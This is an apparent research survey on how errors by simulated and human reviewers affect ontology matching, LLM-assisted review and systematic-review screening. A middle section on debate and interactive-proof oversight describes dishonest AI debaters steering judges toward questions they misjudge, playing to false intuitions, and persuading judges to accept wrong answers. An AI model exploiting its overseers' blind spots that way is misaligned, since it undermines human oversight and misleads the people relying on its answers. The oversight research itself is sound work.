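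With a perfect oracle, both figures are 100%. The table compares the predicted and reported falls, and does the same for the share of rejections that are correct.

| | Predicted fall | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| ALIN, accepted pairs | 67.1 points | 65.8 points |
| LogMap, accepted pairs | 56.7 points | 57 points |
| ALIN, rejected pairs | 8.3 points | 8.8 points |
| LogMap, rejected pairs | 12.3 points | 12.4 points |

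The close agreement is expected because the organisers programmed the oracle to err at this rate on every kind of pair. Chance should still cause small differences, as should, for ALIN, the slightly different set of questions at each error rate. The formula with a single *e* would not fit a human reviewer who found wrong pairs easier to judge than correct ones.

### Results since 2023

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) contains the most recent published results. ALIN and LogMap were again the only participants. On the Anatomy task, LogMap's F-measure fell from 0.912 with a perfect oracle to 0.873 at a 30% error rate, the same 3.9-point loss as in 2023. ALIN's fell from 0.932 to 0.865, a 6.7-point loss that was nearly half its 2023 loss. The impact of oracle errors was still linear for ALIN and supralinear for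 LogMap.

ALIN now sends the oracle far fewer wrong pairs. With a perfect oracle, it sent 746 pairs in total, roughly half as many as in 2018. At a 30% error rate, 50% of the pairs the oracle accepted were correct, which implies that about 30% of all the pairs sent were correct, compared with 17% in 2023.

In the Conference task, ALIN still lost 21.6 points and LogMap 4.3. OAEI (2026) includes the track again, with results scheduled for 30 September 2026.

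ALIN's unaided F-measure on the Anatomy task also rose, from 0.835 in 2023 to 0.913 in 2025, so a reviewer now has less to add. In 2023, an oracle with a 20% error rate still improved ALIN's output, but in 2025 Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report an F-measure of 0.909 with a 10% error rate, slightly lower than with no oracle. If the score falls evenly between the tested rates, an oracle now stops helping at an error rate of about 8%.

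## Procedures designed for a judge who makes mistakes

The simulated oracle in the Interactive Track errs on randomly chosen pairs, and no matcher tries to identify them. Researchers who study human oversight of AI worry about a harder case, in which a human judge is wrong on a small share of questions and a capable system may steer towards those questions, much as a generator can learn to exploit a flawed verifier. Since nobody knows in advance which questions these are, several recent procedures try to limit the damage the errors can do.

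Most of this work builds on *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument. In the versions that theorists study, the debaters break a large claim into smaller ones, choose one they dispute, and repeat this until the human has only a small question to judge. A person can then help settle a claim far too long to check in full, but the outcome depends heavily on each small ruling.

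### An assumption about how often the judge errs

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has set out how debate might cope with a judge's errors. He starts from an ideal computation that consults the human wherever it needs to and is too long to run in full. Debate is a shortcut to its result. The computation can overcome random errors by asking enough questions, but to avoid a systematic error it has to find different questions that the human gets right. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask, so he adds an explicit assumption:

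the judge is wrong on at most a share *ε* of questions drawn from a distribution *μ*

The distribution gives each possible question its chance of coming up. The assumption limits how common the judge's errors are but doesn't locate them.

Irving then changes the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may pick a set of questions whose total probability under *μ* is at most *ε*. Whenever the judge answers one of these questions, Bob can replace the answer with any he likes.

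If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives any such interference. Suppose her claim is false and she could win only because the judge errs on certain questions. By assumption, those questions fit within Bob's allowance, so he can choose them all and supply the right answers without having to persuade the judge that the original answers were wrong.

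The rule prevents false accepts, but it rejects true claims that have only fragile support, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can alter ten answers. If Alice's true claim depends on a single answer, she loses. If it depends on the majority of 99 answers and 66 support her, Bob would have to alter 17, so she wins. If only 55 support her, he needs to alter six, so she loses.

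### When a debater chooses the questions

Suppose 10,000 different questions normally come up, all equally often, and the judge gets 100 of them wrong. The judge's error rate is 1%, including in debates whose final questions are a random sample of the 10,000. If a dishonest debater discovers a few of the 100 and steers every debate to them, the judge is wrong every time. If the debater manages this in 30% of debates and the other final questions are random, the judge is wrong in about 31% of all debates. A test on ordinary questions would still show a 1% error rate.

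Irving calls the ordinary questions the *natural distribution* and those that trained debaters put to the judge the *induced distribution*. The guarantee requires the judge's error rate and the share of answers Bob may alter to be measured on the same distribution. If the judge gets 31% of the answers in the induced distribution wrong and Bob may alter only 1% of them, Bob can't correct most of the mistakes.

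Using the natural distribution for both would solve that problem, since the judge's 100 errors would fit within Bob's allowance. But any other 100 questions would fit too, so Bob could defeat true claims about any sufficiently unusual subject. A commenter on the UK AISI post gives the extreme example of a judge who knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. A debate about one program involves only a tiny fraction of all possible programs. If Bob can choose his set after hearing the question, he can change every relevant answer, and Alice wins only if she can prove the result without the judge.

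Researchers can observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In both cases, they still have to assume the judge's error share.

Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask it about each question as it arises. Cliff restarts from the same saved state every time, so its choices can't depend on earlier questions. The organisers can test it on a sample from *μ* to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to reject, which could be very hard, and Irving has not found a way to build up the set during the debate. Realistic debaters could also choose only sets they can describe efficiently, and these might not cover all of the judge's errors.

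### Accepting a claim after enough passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a procedure with only one model. The model makes a claim, and a human asks for details and checks them. The idea comes from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Unlike the classical verifier, which carries out every check perfectly, the human can make mistakes.

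Two numbers describe each check. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the human does the check properly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the human does it properly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the human gets wrong, so its chance of passing is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The procedure uses an upper limit on the false-accept rate *f* of one check. A running score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this limit. The human accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For a *δ* of 5%, the score has to reach 20. The human rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then has at most a *δ* chance of acceptance, whatever the model answers.

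The procedure is a cascade. Its guarantee requires the limit on each check to hold whatever happened before, but the checks don't have to be independent. One way to meet this requirement is to choose at random what to check each time.

A true claim must also pass every check, so its chance of acceptance is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the checks, where *a* is the lowest chance that the model gives a usable answer.

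Suppose a ten-session conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two places at once, and the organiser checks one at random each time. A faulty schedule breaks at least one requirement, so *q* is 0.99. If the organiser does 90% of checks properly, the limit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, because 0.991^332 is just under 0.05.

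The guarantee for a sound schedule is then worthless, because even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.9^332, or less than one in a quadrillion. To guarantee a 90% chance, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks. Following up suspicious answers may expose a conflict sooner, but those checks don't count towards the guarantee. If each check has only a one-in-five chance of being random, the required number of checks rises to 1,663.

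The procedure works much better when one check is likely to expose an error. For example, a quick test with random numbers catches a wrong matrix product at least half the time. For two 20-by-20 matrices, five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a correct product passes 91% of the time. Four tests would miss the 5% target for false acceptance, and six would miss the 90% target for true acceptance. Multiplying the matrices in full would catch every error if the human did it perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues assume a 6.2% chance of a slip, which is above the 5% target. This comparison depends on their assumptions about mental effort, because full multiplication also meets both targets if they halve its assumed mental load.

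The value of *c* has to hold for every check, however the model presents its answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate can't justify that value, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes people more likely to err. This is the problem of chosen questions again. Nobody yet knows whether people can do the checks reliably enough.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the acceptance threshold. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been told to defend. On a harder exam, where Sonnet answered normally, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers and 25% of its correct ones, so acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right. With a different pair of models, the questioner did much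 better on the same exam, accepting 37% of wrong first answers and 73% of correct ones.

### Arguments that survive small errors

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They expect random errors in judging to cancel out during training, so they require a limit only on systematic errors. The experiments with noisy rewards support this only in part, since random errors made some models much worse.

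A model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so their limit covers both how far the human judgments stray from the truth and how far the model strays from those judgments. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but warn that the results may not carry over to other fields. Where the answers are unknown, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows what level of systematic error would be low enough. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, which is close to Bob's power to overrule the judge.

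The sketch also requires *stability*, which means small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion. The debate procedure that Buhl and colleagues have in mind gives no answer when an argument is unstable. This avoids false conclusions, but the procedure is of little use if many important questions have only unstable arguments.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, quantify stability. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because two thirds of the published papers on it are sound and support it. If the majority is really against her, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so if Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report. If she instead cites 50 papers out of 99, a single false report could decide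 the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

The measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*, written *ρ*, and it is 4 in the first case. Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds an agreed limit on *ρ*. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities that the same calculation provides, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After *d* levels, the human judges the last claim. If Alice's original claim was false, she loses with a probability of at least

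1/*ρ*^*d*

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching her in one run is 1 in 64, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would take 970,299 questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better if it uses the human only as a source of answers.

Unlike Irving, they include no error share and treat the human's answer to the last question as correct by definition. A simple calculation shows that if the judge errs randomly in 1% of runs, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs, so a single loss can no longer show that she lied. With four levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to 0.4% per run, which is lower than the judge's 1% error rate. Comparing the number of losses over many more runs could still overcome random errors, but not consistent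 errors on the questions that expose the lie.

### How judges have erred in debates

The theory allows for any error rate, but the few experiments suggest that a realistic rate may be uncomfortably high. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated hard questions about science-fiction stories before judges who had not read the stories and saw only the arguments and short quotations. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a *consultant*, a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judges accepted it in 40% of sessions.

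Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong, often finding several causes for one mistake:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |

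There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough. Some of these causes have simple remedies, such as requiring a second round. False intuitions are more worrying because a debater can learn to exploit them. When the judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, so their confidence was only a limited guide to their mistakes.

The 16% error rate was measured on deliberately hard questions, so *ε* could be different for other questions, or for the small final questions in the theoretical versions of debate. It could also be higher on the same questions with stronger opponents, since Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies. AI debaters based on GPT-4 argued less well than people, and debate between them brought no improvement over consultancy.

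Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks with language models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on most other tasks it brought little or no benefit over the judge alone. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, they convinced the judges about as often with wrong answers as with right ones, so a judge's acceptance was nearly useless as evidence that an answer was right. Judges in debates were better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, though they also rejected more of its correct choices.

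These models are old, and their training encouraged honesty, which may have made them poor at defending wrong answers. Neither experiment trained debaters to win, so neither measured the error rate on the questions a trained debater would seek out.

### Checking the error share without the answers

A commenter on the UK AISI post objected that nobody can verify *ε* by experiment. Many questions that people want an AI system's help with have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

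One reply was that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers. If researchers also know the distribution of questions, they can compare the judge with the team on a sample. This would catch careless mistakes and gaps in one person's knowledge, but it would miss any error that the team shares. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and the team corrects ten of them but repeats the other 20 errors. If the team makes no other mistakes, the comparison gives an error rate of 1% instead of the true 3%. If Bob's allowance were 1%, he could then correct at most a third of the judge's errors.

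The other reply was that researchers could choose *ε* by raising Bob's allowance until the debates stopped producing useful results, then lowering it a little. This option "isn't amazing", according to the reply. It finds the largest allowance that still leaves the system useful, but the judge's true error share could be larger.

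## What simulated reviewers can show about human ones

An experimenter who simulates a human reviewer chooses how often the program errs, much as theorists of debate have to assume how often the judge errs. The results describe a real reviewer only to the extent that the simulated errors resemble that person's.

### What follows from the assumption, and what doesn't

Once the error model is fixed, a simulation can show how accurate the output will be, the error rate at which review stops helping, and which of two pipelines loses less from the same mistakes. A team can use these findings before hiring any reviewers. For example, if its matcher gains from review only below an 8% error rate, the team can test its curators against that figure.

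The ranking of pipelines is the least reliable of these results, because it can change even when the error rate stays the same. An experimenter who simulated only reviewers who make independent errors each time they check an item would recommend triple checking to everyone, but this doesn't help a reviewer who repeats the same errors.

Simulations of this kind cannot show a person's actual error rate, which candidates that person gets wrong, or how they react to the system. The simulated expert in OAEI's Interactive Track also behaves in ways no human expert would. Its errors on LogMap's three questions about a pair appear to be independent. At a 30% error rate, it would therefore call the same entry both broader and narrower than its partner in 9% of the pairs for which neither is true. A person would notice the contradiction, and would need hours to answer the 1,164 questions in the anatomy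 task, while OAEI reports that LogMap finishes the whole run in less than a minute.

### A language model and the "20% expert"

Lushnei and colleagues used simulated experts as a benchmark for language models. They tested five models, each with six wordings of the question, on the doubtful pairs from nine matching tasks. The best combination was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plainly worded question that listed synonyms. They then compared LogMap's output using this model with its output using simulated experts who erred 0%, 20% and 30% of the time. On most tasks, the model performed similarly to the 20% expert.

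The average verdicts fit that description fairly well. The model accepted 82% of correct pairs and rejected 73% of wrong ones, so Youden's J (*t* − *f*) was 0.55. An expert with a symmetric error rate *e* has a J of 1 − 2*e*, so a J of 0.55 corresponds to an error rate of 22.5%. The individual tasks look very different. In the table, the share of wrong verdicts is calculated from the reported rates and counts.

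| Matching task | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs rejected | Verdicts that were wrong | F-measure, LogMap alone | F-measure with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | 95% | 74% | 12% | 0.880 | 0.898 |
| OMIM and ORDO (genetic and rare diseases) | 94% | 88% | 10% | 0.592 | 0.626 |
| FMA and NCI (anatomy and cancer terms) | 76% | 68% | 28% | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| FMA and SNOMED (anatomy and clinical terms) | 48% | 85% | 36% | 0.710 | 0.694 |
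| Average of all nine tasks | 82% | 73% | 23% | 0.737 | 0.749 |

No symmetric expert resembles the model on the FMA and SNOMED task. The model accepted only 48% of correct pairs, an error rate of 52%, but rejected 85% of wrong pairs, an error rate of 15%. It rejected about 432 correct pairs and accepted 91 wrong ones, whereas a symmetric expert with a 20% error rate would be expected to reject 166 correct pairs and accept 124 wrong ones. Someone who planned for that expert would expect a modest loss of recall but would lose more than half of the correct pairs sent for review.

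Lushnei and colleagues write that a language model improved the F-measure on all nine tasks. That holds only if one picks the better of two models for each task, because Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the score on both FMA tasks in the table, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it.

The comparison is also a poor measure of the reviewer because the F-measure of the whole output depends little on the reviewer. On the anatomy task, LogMap decides most pairs without the reviewer. If each verdict affects only its own pair, replacing a perfect expert with one who errs 30% of the time lowers the F-measure by only about three points. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 59% of the wrong anatomy pairs it was shown and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26%, yet their final scores were 0.892 and 0.898. Across the nine tasks, both models had the same average score.

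A statistical test found no significant difference between either model and the 20% expert. With only nine tasks, this is weak evidence that they are equal. The newer model's advantage over the 30% expert was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.07), so the evidence for that advantage is also weak.

The model's errors also differed in structure from independent random ones. When Lushnei and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and a lighter version of it four times on three of the tasks, J had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.005. Errors drawn at random on each run would have produced a standard deviation of at least 0.01, even on the largest task. The models evidently made mostly the same mistakes each time, so asking them again would have gained little.

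The wording of the question mattered much more. A small open model, Qwen3-8b, had a J of 0.05 with one prompt and 0.59 with another on the same anatomy pairs. An error rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and how the question is asked, which a simulated expert with a single *e* cannot represent.

Lushnei and colleagues had no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a human expert would have done better than the models. They say that a meaningful study would need people who know the field.

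### Why a 30% expert helped in one study but not in another

Lushnei and colleagues also report that LogMap with an expert who had a 30% error rate still outperformed LogMap alone. In the 2023 Interactive Track, however, LogMap with the same error rate scored 0.873 on the anatomy task, slightly below its automatic score of 0.880.

The share of correct pairs among those sent to the expert explains most of the difference. OAEI counts questions, and there are three for each pair, which makes the share look much smaller. Counted by pair, 74% of those LogMap sent were correct, compared with 64% in the anatomy task of Lushnei and colleagues.

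Without an expert, LogMap accepts all the doubtful anatomy pairs, so it is right on 64% of them in one study and 74% in the other. An expert with a 30% error rate is right on 70%, and so meets the break-even condition only in the first study. LogMap seems to combine the three answers in a way that would raise the expert's 70% only slightly, to 72%.

On the track's Conference task, about 60% of the pairs were correct, and the simulated expert with a 30% error rate left LogMap's score practically unchanged (0.671 compared with 0.670). In Lushnei and colleagues' study, LogMap's own decisions on the doubtful pairs were right 42% to 72% of the time, and in eight of the nine tasks they were right less often than an expert with that error rate. The finding that a 30% expert still helps therefore reflects the questions LogMap asked and its own accuracy on them. A manager can't use it to decide whether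 to hire such an expert for another task.

### How often people reject what they should keep

The best human counterpart in the research literature is the screening of abstracts for systematic reviews, which gather all the research on one question. A screener reads the title and abstract of each paper a search finds and decides whether to keep it. Rejecting a relevant study is a false reject, and nobody may ever look at that study again.

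*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which a single screener missed 13% of relevant studies on average (95% confidence interval 9% to 19%). Two screeners working independently missed about 3% (interval 1% to 5%). Using one screener instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%.

If a study is dropped only when both screeners reject it, two screeners with independent errors would wrongly drop it 1.8% of the time (0.134²). The trial's figure was 2.5%, with an interval that easily includes 1.8%. Two people's mistakes may be close to independent in this setting, which is more encouraging for double checking than the experiments with panels of language models. One person reading the same abstract twice might not catch as many mistakes.

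Other measurements give quite different rates. *Paper 2*, a guide to rapid reviews, cites a study in which single screeners missed 5% of eligible studies on average, with experienced screeners missing 3% and less experienced ones 6%. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025), the best human result on a balanced set of 800 records was a sensitivity of 77.5%, so people missed at least 22% of the relevant records. The rates probably differ partly because the studies defined relevance differently, so a simulation that takes an error rate of 5% or 20% from the literature also has to use the source study's definition.

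### Assumptions that the human figures contradict

A uniform simulation gives every reviewer the same error rate on every topic. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* describes an inexperienced screener who missed between 3% and 24% of the relevant studies, depending on the review. Another screener missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies in one review. If that screener had missed each study independently with the trial's average probability of 13%, the chance of missing so many would be about one in 150,000.

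Such an outlier matters more than its effect on the average suggests. In three of seven single screenings, the missed studies would have substantially changed the findings of the meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results. A simulation can match the average miss rate exactly and still never produce a review in which one person's misunderstanding of the topic leads to the wrong conclusion.

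A reviewer's error rate can also change during the work. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026) notes that human judgments can shift over time as reviewers unconsciously adjust their criteria. Tiredness increases both false accepts and false rejects, but stricter criteria increase false rejects and reduce false accepts, so the total number of errors may hardly change.

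A single *e* also ties the false-reject rate to the false-accept rate, although the two vary separately. According to *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026), language models now match the human sensitivity of 86.6% in abstract screening, but people are better at excluding irrelevant papers. Two reviewers with the same false-reject rate can therefore send very different amounts of useless material to the next stage.

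The false-accept rate matters most when relevant studies are rare. A screener with 91% precision on a balanced set would have only 9% precision if one record in a hundred were relevant. In the study with the 800 balanced records, the best language model had 93% precision on that set, but on nearly 120,000 records from real searches the best combinations had between 0.4% and 10%.

The last assumption concerns difficulty, and the evidence from screening is thinner here. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025), human reviewers disagreed about 22 of 160 abstracts. An AI system erred on 27% of those 22 and on 17% of the other 138, as one would expect if some abstracts are hard for everybody. But the 27% comes from six errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

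### When people approve what the machine proposes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A reviewer in an accept-or-reject pipeline always sees a recommendation, but the screening figures above measure only how well people sort papers, not how seeing a recommendation changes their verdicts.

The busy users simulated by Lockhart and colleagues, whose silence counted as agreement with the classifier, offer a simple way to program it. In an accept-or-reject pipeline, agreeing with the machine means accepting the candidate. If *b* is the share of candidates that a reviewer approves without looking, the two acceptance rates become

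*t*′ = *b* + (1 − *b*)*t*

*f*′ = *b* + (1 − *b*)*f*

A reviewer who approves 30% of candidates unread and misjudges 10% of the rest accepts 93% of correct candidates and 37% of incorrect ones, compared with 90% and 10% if they read everything. When 80% of candidates are correct, this habit raises the overall error rate only from 10% to 13%, which a supervisor might not notice. When 20% are correct, the error rate rises to 31%. The habit therefore does the most damage when a previously reliable generator starts to fail.

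The two formulas also suggest an experiment. One group of reviewers judges a set of candidates with known answers without seeing a recommendation, and another group judges the same set with the recommendation visible. The rise in false accepts gives an estimate of *b*:

*b* = (*f*′ − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

The true-accept rate should then rise by the amount this *b* predicts. If it doesn't, people are doing something other than approving candidates without reading them. For example, they may be reading the machine's explanation and finding it convincing, in which case false accepts would cluster on wrong answers with good explanations.

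Human judges can be persuaded in this way. In the story debates described earlier, judges who heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer accepted it 40% of the time. Those consultants were trying to persuade, so the figure doesn't estimate how people ordinarily approve AI output, but it does mean that a constant *b* could be too mild an assumption. Reviewers may also approve more candidates unread after a long run of correct ones. In that case *b* would depend on the generator's past accuracy, and a simulation with a constant *b* would miss this.

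### Errors in the reference answers

Human and simulated reviewers are both scored against reference answers, which people usually wrote. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, point out that tests of automated screening normally use human reviewers as the gold standard, although they make errors too.

Suppose that a reviewer is wrong on a share *e* of candidates and the reference on a share *r*, independently of each other, and that each candidate has only two possible labels. The reviewer disagrees with the reference whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is

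*e* + *r* − 2*er*

If the reference is wrong on a fraction *r* of candidates, a perfect reviewer has a measured error rate of *r*, and no reviewer whose errors are independent of the reference's can have a lower measured rate. For example, if the reference is wrong on 5% of candidates, a reviewer who is wrong on 16.7% appears to be wrong on 20%.

Simulated experts avoid this penalty because the program copies their right answers from the reference. An expert set to err 20% of the time has a measured error rate of 20%, even if the reference is faulty. In a comparison like that of Lushnei and colleagues, faults in the reference therefore tend to make the language model look worse than the simulated expert. The anatomy reference was curated by hand, but the references for the other eight tasks come from public resources that link medical vocabularies. In the FMA and SNOMED task, the model rejected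 432 pairs that the reference lists as correct. Some of those pairs may be wrong, but specialists would need to review them to find out how many.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a search finds 50 relevant studies and the people who prepared the reference missed 13% of them, or about six. A perfect screener keeps all 50 and gets a measured precision of 88%, while a screener who misses the same six gets 100%. A model that had memorised the reference would benefit in the same way. Lushnei and colleagues tested for memorisation by asking about pairs using only their identification codes, and found hardly any sign of it (J was about 0.01).

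In the study of 160 abstracts, one additional researcher settled the 22 disagreements, and the researchers treated those decisions as correct. The AI system's measured accuracy was 82%, but its true accuracy was 86% if that researcher was wrong in all six disputed cases counted as AI errors. A score of 85% would therefore not be enough to show that a rival system was better.

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, used simulation to estimate how high a classifier can score when people disagree about the correct labels. The study used 343 web pages that several people had rated for controversy. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen controversial page above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one. Foley simulated human predictions and human "truth" 10,000 times under each of six combinations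 of assumptions and recorded the AUC that a simulated person achieved.

| Simulated person's answer | Labels treated as the truth | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One real rating of the page, drawn at random | Average of the page's ratings | 0.890 |
| One real rating of the page, drawn at random | Another such draw | 0.852 |
| True label, changed as often as people confuse those labels | One real rating, drawn at random | 0.836 |
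| True label, changed at random 36% of the time | Average of the page's ratings | 0.639 |

The best published classifier had an AUC of 0.856. Foley concluded that the collection was used up, since a classifier that scores much higher than a simulated person may be learning the noise in the labels. The warning is reasonable, but the highest score a person could achieve depends heavily on the error model. The published classifier already far exceeds that score under the uniform model in the last row, while it still has some room to improve under the model in the first row.

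The uniform model's error rate is also doubtful. Foley set it to 36%, which is one minus the raters' 64% agreement. But an error by either rater can cause a disagreement, so the disagreement rate overstates each rater's error rate. With two possible labels and independent, symmetric errors, 64% agreement would imply that each rater errs about 23% of the time.

### Building a simulated reviewer that resembles a person

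To draw conclusions about people, an experimenter should vary the structure of the simulated errors as well as their rate. At a minimum, this means keeping the average error rate the same while testing errors that are redrawn at each review, errors that repeat whenever the same candidate is reviewed, errors that are more frequent on harder candidates, a bias towards accepting, and a share of candidates approved unread. If the same pipeline performs best in every case, its lead probably doesn't depend on which case is closest to how people err. If the best pipeline changes, the experimenter needs to measure which of these errors human reviewers make.

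Simulating reviewers with uniform errors may understate the harm that realistic errors do. Gu and colleagues trained classifiers on labels with realistic errors and on labels with the same share of random ones. Realistic errors were harder to deal with when there were two possible labels, but random errors tended to be harder when there were many. Label errors also did more harm when one class was much rarer than the other, so a simulation should keep the real proportion of correct candidates.

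The next step is to fit the simulated reviewer's errors to repeated human verdicts. Several people judge the same sample of candidates, taken from the queue the pipeline will produce, and some of them judge part of it again after a few weeks. Comparing verdicts from different people shows which candidates are hard for everybody, and comparing one person's verdicts on the same candidates shows how many errors are fresh rather than repeated. Where specialists have established the right answers, the sample also gives separate values for *t* and *f*.

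Agreement between two reviewers is not enough to establish their error rates. The reviewers who disagreed on 22 of 160 abstracts would each have an error rate of about 7% if their errors were independent and symmetric. If they also made some of the same mistakes, the true rate would be higher, because shared mistakes don't show up as disagreements.

The simplest fitted simulation draws one of the real verdicts on each candidate, as in the first two rows of Foley's table. It requires no assumptions about what makes a candidate hard to judge, but it works only for candidates that several people have judged. For the rest, Foley suggests estimating how often people confuse each label with each of the others. In the web-page data, when one rater chose "clearly non-controversial", another agreed 75% of the time, compared with 48% for "possibly non-controversial". A single error rate would hide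 this difference. The estimate still treats all pages with the same label as equally hard, so anyone who builds a simulation on it should set some verdicts aside and check that the simulation reproduces them.

Whatever the model, a report should state how many errors of each kind occurred. JarvisOM, the matcher that trained classifiers on the oracle's answers, asked only seven or eight questions. With seven questions and a 10% error rate, 48% of runs contain no wrong verdicts. Its average score at that error rate therefore combines error-free runs with runs in which one or two mistakes did a lot of damage.

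For the same reason, an average needs a measure of the spread across runs. In the anatomy task of Lushnei and colleagues, the counts imply that a 30% expert would raise LogMap's F-measure by only about 0.1 points. Chance alone would move the score by about 0.3 points between single runs and by 0.09 between averages of ten runs, so a ten-run average could easily show a small loss. If a simulation gives errors to whole groups of related candidates, the spread is wider and more runs are needed.

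Running the simulation more times reduces only the uncertainty from its random draws. If the error rates were fitted to three curators, a thousand runs give precise results for those three but don't show how a fourth would do. The experimenter can get some idea of that by leaving out each curator in turn, fitting the simulation to the others, and comparing its forecast with the pipeline's real output when the omitted curator gives the verdicts.
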